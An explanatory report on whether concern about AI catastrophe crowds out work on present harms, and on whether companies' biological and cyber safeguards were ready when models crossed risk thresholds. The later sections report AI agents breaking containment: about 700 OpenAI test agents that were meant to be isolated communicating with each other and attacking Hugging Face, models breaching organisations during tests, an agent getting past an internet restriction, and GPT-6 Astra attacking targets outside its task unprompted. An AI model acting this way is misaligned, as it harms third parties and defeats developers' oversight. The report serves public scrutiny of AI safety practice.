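A company that hires a biosecurity specialist has less money left for someone who checks hiring tools for bias. Critics say that fear of catastrophe has shifted many such decisions toward future risks, and has also drawn the attention of the public and lawmakers away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examined the premises of this argument and found little support for it, but they had few measurements to work with. Others have since tried to measure the effect in different settings, and a result in one may not hold in another. For example, voters could stay worried about deepfakes while companies cut the staff who deal with them, and a legislature could act on both kinds of risk while researchers studied only one.

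### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms that AI causes now, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

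Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they judged only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

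The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked true by chance, so the adjusted values account for the number tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
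|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
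| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though usually by too little to rule out chance. Those ratings should have fallen if concern about catastrophe had reduced concern about present harms.

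The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rating rose slightly in Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of only one, as in Study 2. Given the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in Study 3, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, but a slight one is still possible.

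People also started out more worried about present harms. In Study 3, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The evidence suggests that the public's concern about future risks does not greatly reduce its concern about present harms. Study 1 even suggests that alarm about one kind of risk increases alarm about the other, although the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi tried to repeat it.

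The experiments can't show much about company budgets. A participant can rate every risk highly, but an executive who spends a salary on one team can't spend it on another. Executives also respond to investors, lawsuits and their own beliefs about AI, which the experiments didn't measure. The participants read five headlines once, whereas officials and company staff have been hearing about extinction for years.

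Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than her paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but considers the question still open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

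### Searches, grants and a summit in 2023

Erich Grunewald looked for evidence of displacement in what people and institutions did, and Swoboda and colleagues later relied on his analysis. He works in AI governance and places himself closer to those who worry about extinction. His evidence covers only the first months after the warnings of spring 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

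Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. As interest in existential risk rose, so did searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, while searches for copyright and AI ethics fell. He admitted that his model was inaccurate, since other events could have affected several kinds of search at once.

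He also checked grants and found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year as in 2021, when it gave $0.57 million over five years. Foundations can take months to arrange a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. The grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

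His best evidence for displacement came from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That may be a sensible division of labour, but the ministers who attended still spent most of those discussions on future dangers. The summit is evidence of displacement on one agenda, but the searches and grants mostly suggest that interest in both kinds of risk grew.

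### What companies and universities publish

A company's published research gives some idea of what it works on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and privacy as well as efforts to make models behave as intended. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among the institutions. On that basis, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'.

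Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas in which AI products might hurt people or expose companies to lawsuits. The last column of the table shows how many of the matching papers also counted as safety research.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
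| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

These subjects account for 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. The remaining papers include work on making models more capable, so the other 96% of company research is not all about future catastrophes.

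Even so, there are large gaps. The universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but on misinformation they published more than six for every company paper. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in total on moderation and filtering, which companies use to control products already on the market. They also found that companies had become less interested in bias and were publishing more on alignment and on testing models before release.

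This is good evidence that researchers neglected harms from deployed products, but weaker evidence that work on catastrophe displaced research on those harms, because the categories mix the two. Strauss and colleagues count both a paper on power-seeking models and one on making a chatbot helpful and harmless to its users as alignment research. Their alignment category also contained several papers on flattery and persuasion, which they had to pick out separately. Growth in alignment research could therefore come from either kind of work.

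Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. They trace alignment research to writers who worried about extinction, and they say this philosophy leads people to see the model itself as the source of danger and to look less at how companies sell it and how people use it. This history is plausible, but they do not test how much of the gap it explains. A test might compare companies whose leaders fear extinction with companies whose leaders don't.

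The universities are a partial comparison, and they did only slightly better than the companies. Strauss and colleagues would answer that the same philosophy reached universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. But they also describe an obstacle unrelated to extinction. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders rarely see them. A company that published evidence of harm might also help someone sue it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to this data.

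The counts are rough because a keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words and picks up papers that merely apply AI to medicine or finance. The eight subjects also leave out most research on discrimination, which Strauss and colleagues put in a separate category for ethics and bias. The collection ends in March 2025, so it cannot show whether companies have changed course since.

Papers are also an incomplete record of effort. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors. A company could employ hundreds of people to investigate fraud and protect distressed users without any of them writing a paper.

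### What companies spend

Staff numbers and budgets would be better evidence, but companies disclose very little about either. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to describe their technical safety teams, say how many full-time staff they had, and distinguish immediate product safety from research on future problems. Complete answers would have largely settled the dispute, but the institute did not get them.

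Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a headcount. It reported ten or more technical staff in a centre that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes.

In the survey, OpenAI listed teams or projects on dangerous capabilities, interpretability and models that scheme against their users, but none on discrimination or deepfakes. It had little reason to list people who work on other harms, because it was asked about teams researching topics such as scalable oversight and dangerous-capability tests. Elsewhere in the survey, it described new tests for how its models respond to users in distress.

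OpenAI has a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health, which attracted more than 1,000 applications. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core area.

Comparing the two sums is misleading, because the Foundation's money also goes to health and curing disease, and the independent testing and industry standards it plans to support could protect present users too. Neither sum shows what OpenAI spends on its own safety staff. But the applications suggest that researchers wanted to do far more work on mental health than $2 million would pay for.

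Company accounts don't supply the missing information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has divided spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and remaining costs, with no category for safety. But it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

None of these disclosures shows how a large lab divides its staff or money between present and future harms. Calo may be right that companies find it cheaper to discuss hypothetical threats than to fix existing problems, but outsiders can't check that from these figures. The figures also don't show whether work on future risks has displaced work on present harms or whether both have grown.

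### Grades for both kinds of risk

The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on existential safety and current harms. If preparing for catastrophe takes attention and money from protecting present users, companies with better existential-safety grades should have worse current-harms grades. The existential-safety grade covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models, its technical research and its support for outside researchers. The current-harms grade covers safety benchmarks, privacy and the company's record on serious incidents, among other things.

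| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades are evidence against a trade-off between work on future risks and work on present harms. The three companies that avoided an F for existential safety also have the three best grades for current harms. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing, those three average about 2.2 for current harms and the other six average 0.8.

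This doesn't prove that work on one kind of risk helps with the other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may simply have more money and staff for both, or they may publish more work that reviewers can give them credit for. Some reviewers may also have graded the same company in both areas, so a good impression in one could have raised its grade in the other. The grades also don't show what Anthropic would have done for present users if it had never worried about extinction. But they count against a simple version of the distraction argument, because companies that pay little attention to extinction have not, on the whole, treated their users better. xAI and Mistral failed in both areas, which looks like general neglect.

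The grades also reflect the views of the Future of Life Institute, which designed them and exists to reduce large-scale risks. It grades existential safety as a separate category, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential-risk strategy. Its index also records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These views may help explain why no company earned more than a D+ for existential safety. A low grade in that category means that reviewers found the company's plans inadequate, but the company may still have spent a great deal on them.

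In 2026, the Institute broadened its category of current harms to include serious incidents and military use. It concedes that the category still leaves out effects such as damage to education and to users' independence of mind and probably understates the harm.

One of its reviewers made a complaint much like the distraction argument, that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly when they tested their models. The reviewer called this focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". So a company can get a better grade than its rivals on current harms and still aim its most careful tests at other dangers.

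### Two California laws

California's legislature passed one law on future AI risks and another on present harms in the same session, so the state is a useful test of whether work on one crowds out work on the other. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on *companion chatbots*, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Both laws took effect on January 1, 2026.

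SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risk.

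SB 243 regulates companion chatbots themselves. An operator must make clear that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't offer the chatbot without a procedure for handling talk of suicide, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

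Enforcement also differs. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and these run up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 243, the law on present harms, an injured person can sue the operator even if the state doesn't act, and can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In this case, lawmakers acted on both kinds of risk. SB 53 doesn't seem to have used up their time or their willingness to regulate AI companies. SB 243 also covers some firms that SB 53 doesn't, because it applies to operators even if they haven't trained a very large model.

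Newsom's vetoes suggest that worry about burdening a valuable industry limits both efforts. In 2024, he rejected a stricter bill on catastrophic risk. On the day he signed SB 243, he rejected AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought the restrictions were so broad that they amounted to a ban for minors. In both areas, he accepted the milder law and turned down the stricter one, a pattern that worry about the industry explains better than a preference for addressing future risks over present ones.

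California is only one state, and a law about chatbots doesn't help someone who loses a job to a biased algorithm. The laws also don't show how much effort officials put into enforcing each one.

### The European Union's list of risks

The European Union is a harder case because present harms and future risks competed for places on the same list. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which it defines broadly to include effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply, and they published several drafts.

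The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four kinds of risk in every case: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters had moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could consider.

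Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the European Commission. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on, and that risks to fundamental rights and democracy should be among the mandatory ones. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected people's access to reliable information. Some companies thought the code still demanded too much. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went beyond the Act.

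One legal argument for the shorter list is that the Act ties systemic risk to the unusually powerful capabilities of the largest models, whereas a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily. Other parts of the Act deal with AI used in hiring. The argument is less convincing for harms that grow with a model's reach, because a biased model that millions of people consult could affect far more people than a single hiring tool.

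The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. It keeps the four mandatory risks but also requires companies that sign up to its safety chapter to look for others, such as threats to public mental health, discrimination, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Each company decides for itself whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model, a choice it does not have about biological weapons.

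This is the closest the evidence comes to showing displacement. Discrimination, a present harm, lost its guaranteed place on the code's list, while the main catastrophic risks kept theirs. But those risks had been on the list from the start, so no new risk displaced discrimination. Automated AI research, a future concern, also lost its separate entry, and industry was pressing the drafters to simplify the code. The change shows which risks the drafters protected when they had to shorten the list, but not whether discrimination would have stayed if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

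Many governments lack the means to deal with either kind of risk. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing AI systems, checking companies' claims and holding those companies accountable. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Officials would need such arrangements to learn that a chatbot had encouraged a suicide or that a model had nearly escaped its developer's control.

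## Were safeguards ready when models reached the thresholds?

The inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability, stopped working for biological weapons in 2025 and for cyberattacks in 2026. In most cases, the company had said shortly before that its models did not need stronger safeguards. Outsiders can compare that statement with when stronger safeguards became necessary and what safeguards the company had ready.

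It is hard to tell when safeguards became necessary. Companies applied their biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, so the record shows when they stopped being confident that their models were below it. That may have been before or after the models became dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds stronger barriers against misuse and theft. Anthropic requires it once a model can significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

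In February 2025, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below this threshold to release it under ASL-2 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model had still improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the release, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that the model needed those safeguards.

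That model was Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3, but had not established that it did. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic kept the option of removing the new protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

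Anthropic gave two reasons for turning on protections before it was sure a model required them. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to fix the first version. The second reason is a practical objection to keeping a finished safeguard switched off, because some faults appear only in use.

Anthropic began preparing well before the warning that came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2024 it published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards and said its teams were already building them. Claude Opus 4 was released 219 days after that, somewhat more than the 180 days assumed in the earlier timing example. Parts of the system may have been finished sooner. A company that began only after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out would have had about three months to prepare before the release of Opus 4.

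That October, Anthropic also admitted that some of its earlier tests had been weak because they left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It also lengthened the permitted gap between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushing its staff. Better tests are useful, but the longer gap reduced the warning time they were meant to provide.

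### What was in place

The main new protection was a set of classifiers trained to recognise conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic listed the uses it wanted to forbid, acceptable uses that were similar to the forbidden ones, and plainly harmless uses. It had a language model generate example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers checked the user's messages and the model's answers as they appeared, and could stop an answer partway through.

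The classifiers were meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting that reliably get past all of a system's defences. Experts consulted by Anthropic thought an attacker would need help with a long series of steps, so a trick that worked once would be of limited use. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers missed. When someone found a new jailbreak, the company planned to generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers within days or weeks.

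Before the release, Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack the classifiers while they were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not require them. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it found ways to fix. Starting early clearly helped, because testers found these weaknesses before a more dangerous model depended on the classifiers.

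Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wanted access had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the company's standard had anticipated.

Some of the work was unfinished. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic described its limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems as preliminary. These limits make theft easier to catch, because a model's weights are a very large file and would take longer to copy. Anthropic also said it still needed to reduce exceptions to its own controls.

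The classifiers also inconvenienced some harmless users. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reported that Claude had stopped mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had set off the biology filter. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but companies cite this kind of error as a reason not to run such filters on models that don't need them.

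### The change to the security standard

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 had to stop. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider whom a state had compromised.

The new category was broad, covering anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in its public list of changes, but did not publish the number of employees in the category.

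The change bothered Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a blog that monitors AI companies. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he pointed out that many outside attackers can hack an employee's account, so defences that don't have to withstand employees may not withstand those attackers either. He presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

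The timing makes his suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Anthropic might, for example, have met the old standard with temporary measures that it didn't want to keep. The company excluded state weapons programmes on the grounds that the model would not help them much, but that reasoning doesn't cover an employee who steals the weights to sell or publish them. Whether or not he is right, a standard that a company can loosen in the week before it applies gives outsiders little assurance that the safeguards were ready.

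Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, before releasing a model that needed ASL-3, but that promise had lapsed by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson, when asked about this, called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By that point, Anthropic had described the capabilities that would require protection beyond ASL-3, but not all of the protections.

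### Three more companies in the summer of 2025

OpenAI had given a clearer warning than Anthropic. In February 2025, it said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a statement METR quotes in connection with OpenAI's research tool, deep research. About five months later, on July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI described this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create such a threat.

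Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August. The table shows the last models each company had described as lacking dangerous biological capabilities and what Stein-Perlman found when he examined their safeguards.

| Company | Earlier model judged not dangerous | First model with stronger protections | Safeguards against misuse | Main gap in protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4, May | Classifiers, with decent evidence that they worked | Excluded many insiders |
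| OpenAI | o3-pro | ChatGPT agent, July | Classifiers, with decent evidence that they worked | Disclosed almost nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | Classifiers, with almost no details | Credible, but too weak to stop criminal groups |
| xAI | None listed | Grok 4, released in July | Unspecified filters, announced in August | Claimed strong security without evidence |

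xAI's case is the clearest delay. It released Grok 4 in July and only in August said that the model might have dangerous capabilities and required safeguards. Stein-Perlman found its claim to resist determined thieves very implausible. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

He also thought the companies had not shown that the previous generation of models was safe, despite their earlier reassurances. Leading models already outscored almost all expert virologists on written questions in the experts' own specialities. If he was right, safeguards were needed some months before any of these releases, and all the companies were late.

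### A laboratory test of the danger

Written questions can't show whether a model would help an amateur do the practical work. To test this, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices either to use mid-2025 AI models or to rely on the internet alone. The novices attempted harmless tasks in a real laboratory that resembled steps in producing a virus.

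Among novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, so there was no sign that the models helped novices finish. This suggests that companies switched on their biology safeguards in time, and perhaps somewhat early, before most novices could have gained much from the models.

The result is uncertain because so few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of roughly ten percentage points to a rise of roughly seven. A seven-point rise would have doubled the completion rate.

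Still, the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. These results are consistent with a modest benefit.

The trial also complicates the critics' argument about tests. Collman and colleagues warned that tests show only the minimum a model can do, but in this case high scores on written questions seem to have overstated how much the models would help an amateur at a laboratory bench. A company that reacts to written tests may add safeguards early, which means refusing some users answers but leaves time to fix problems with the safeguards.

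Attackers may have more training, time or help than the volunteers did. The models are also old now, and no similar trial with models from 2026 appears to have reported results. Hong and colleagues' finding supports the timing of the 2025 safeguards, but it is not evidence that current models are harmless without them.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

Models were soon attacking real systems, so people did not have to infer the danger of hacking from a trial. In December 2025, OpenAI said its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did not yet reach "High" in cybersecurity, but it was preparing for models that would. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High", again as a precaution. This was OpenAI's first launch at that level in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

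OpenAI had some safeguards ready. It began a programme that gave vetted security workers wider access, and it monitored other users' requests more closely. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework also required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that releasing the model without them broke California's SB 53. OpenAI denied this, saying those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

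A filter on customers' requests stops a criminal from using the model to break into a company, but it doesn't stop the model from breaking into a company during a test. OpenAI's framework requires only "appropriate security controls" while a "High" model is still in development.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's brief independent investigation, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

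The OpenAI incident was the sort of event that safety frameworks exist to prevent, though it did not meet any company's definition of a catastrophe. It happened at a stage where the frameworks' requirements were lightest. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer, in some cases breaking into real systems.

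The companies interrupted some of their work in response. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and reports by Reuters, Axios, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the company did |
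|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack | Moved to contain them |
| July 30 | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April | By August 31, had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cyber | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls |
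| August 18 | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training | Stopped that run, then announced a wider pause for its most capable models |
| September 28 | The press reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

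The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to the agent that got past the internet restriction, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

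These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition, which Collman and colleagues doubted. They are also evidence that the safeguards were not ready, since every pause except the one for Astra came after a model had done something its developer had meant to prevent. In the two months between the Hugging Face attack and September 20, OpenAI did not manage to keep its agents reliably inside their limits.

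### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level, which requires safeguards even during development. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. That was 208 days after OpenAI first rated a model "High" in cybersecurity, less than the 270 days of warning that the hypothetical company in the timing example needed.

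OpenAI had protections on customer use ready by the time it began releasing the model on September 3. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and at first OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It plans to widen that access and loosen the restrictions gradually. This is close to how the companies say thresholds should work, with a company recognising the danger and limiting access before selling the product.

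During development, the protections came later. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so some of that work had been going ahead under weaker ones. Nobody outside the company knows when the model first became capable enough to need the stronger controls. Developers measure a model's abilities after it gains them in training, so they can easily break a rule that applies during development without noticing.

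Before Astra's release, the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

These figures show how much OpenAI relies on the classifiers. They don't describe the public version's behavior, because that version has the classifiers. The newer model was more than four times as likely to attack when nothing stopped it, so OpenAI's training had not made the model itself more restrained. GPT-6.1 Astra later had a similar fault, and OpenAI did not release it.

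Stein-Perlman warned in August 2025 that stopping misuse by customers was the easier problem, and that companies were much less prepared for misaligned models and theft by states. The events of 2026 support his warning about misaligned models. OpenAI had filters for its customers in time for each release, but it had not found a dependable way to control agents during its own tests.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

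Under its original policy, Anthropic would temporarily stop training stronger models whenever its progress outpaced its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival.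 PC Gamer summarized the company's reasoning as a belief that stopping alone is pointless while everyone else races ahead. Critics of thresholds describe the same competitive pressure.

Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic admitted how dangerous the situation was and pressed the American government to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar exceptions into their frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, an Anthropic employee argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might, and that outsiders had too easily taken it for a binding commitment.

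Critics reply that people had relied on it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the earlier versions with getting Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards, encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and helping inspire the laws in California and New York. But he thinks the company changed its requirements when they became inconvenient and did too little to prepare for ASL-4. Under the new version, he says, Anthropic makes arguments it finds reasonable and then decides whether the benefits of a release are worth the risk.

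The thresholds were also becoming harder to apply. On February 10, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the work of a junior AI researcher. If it could, Anthropic would have had to make a formal argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. The company added that this capability was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which was a sensible response to doubt and did not require deciding exactly where the threshold lay.

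In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate, after some readers took version 3.0 to mean that it would never pause. The real change is therefore to outside accountability, because outsiders who could once ask whether Anthropic had met the conditions for continuing can now mainly ask whether its judgment was sound. Later in April, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

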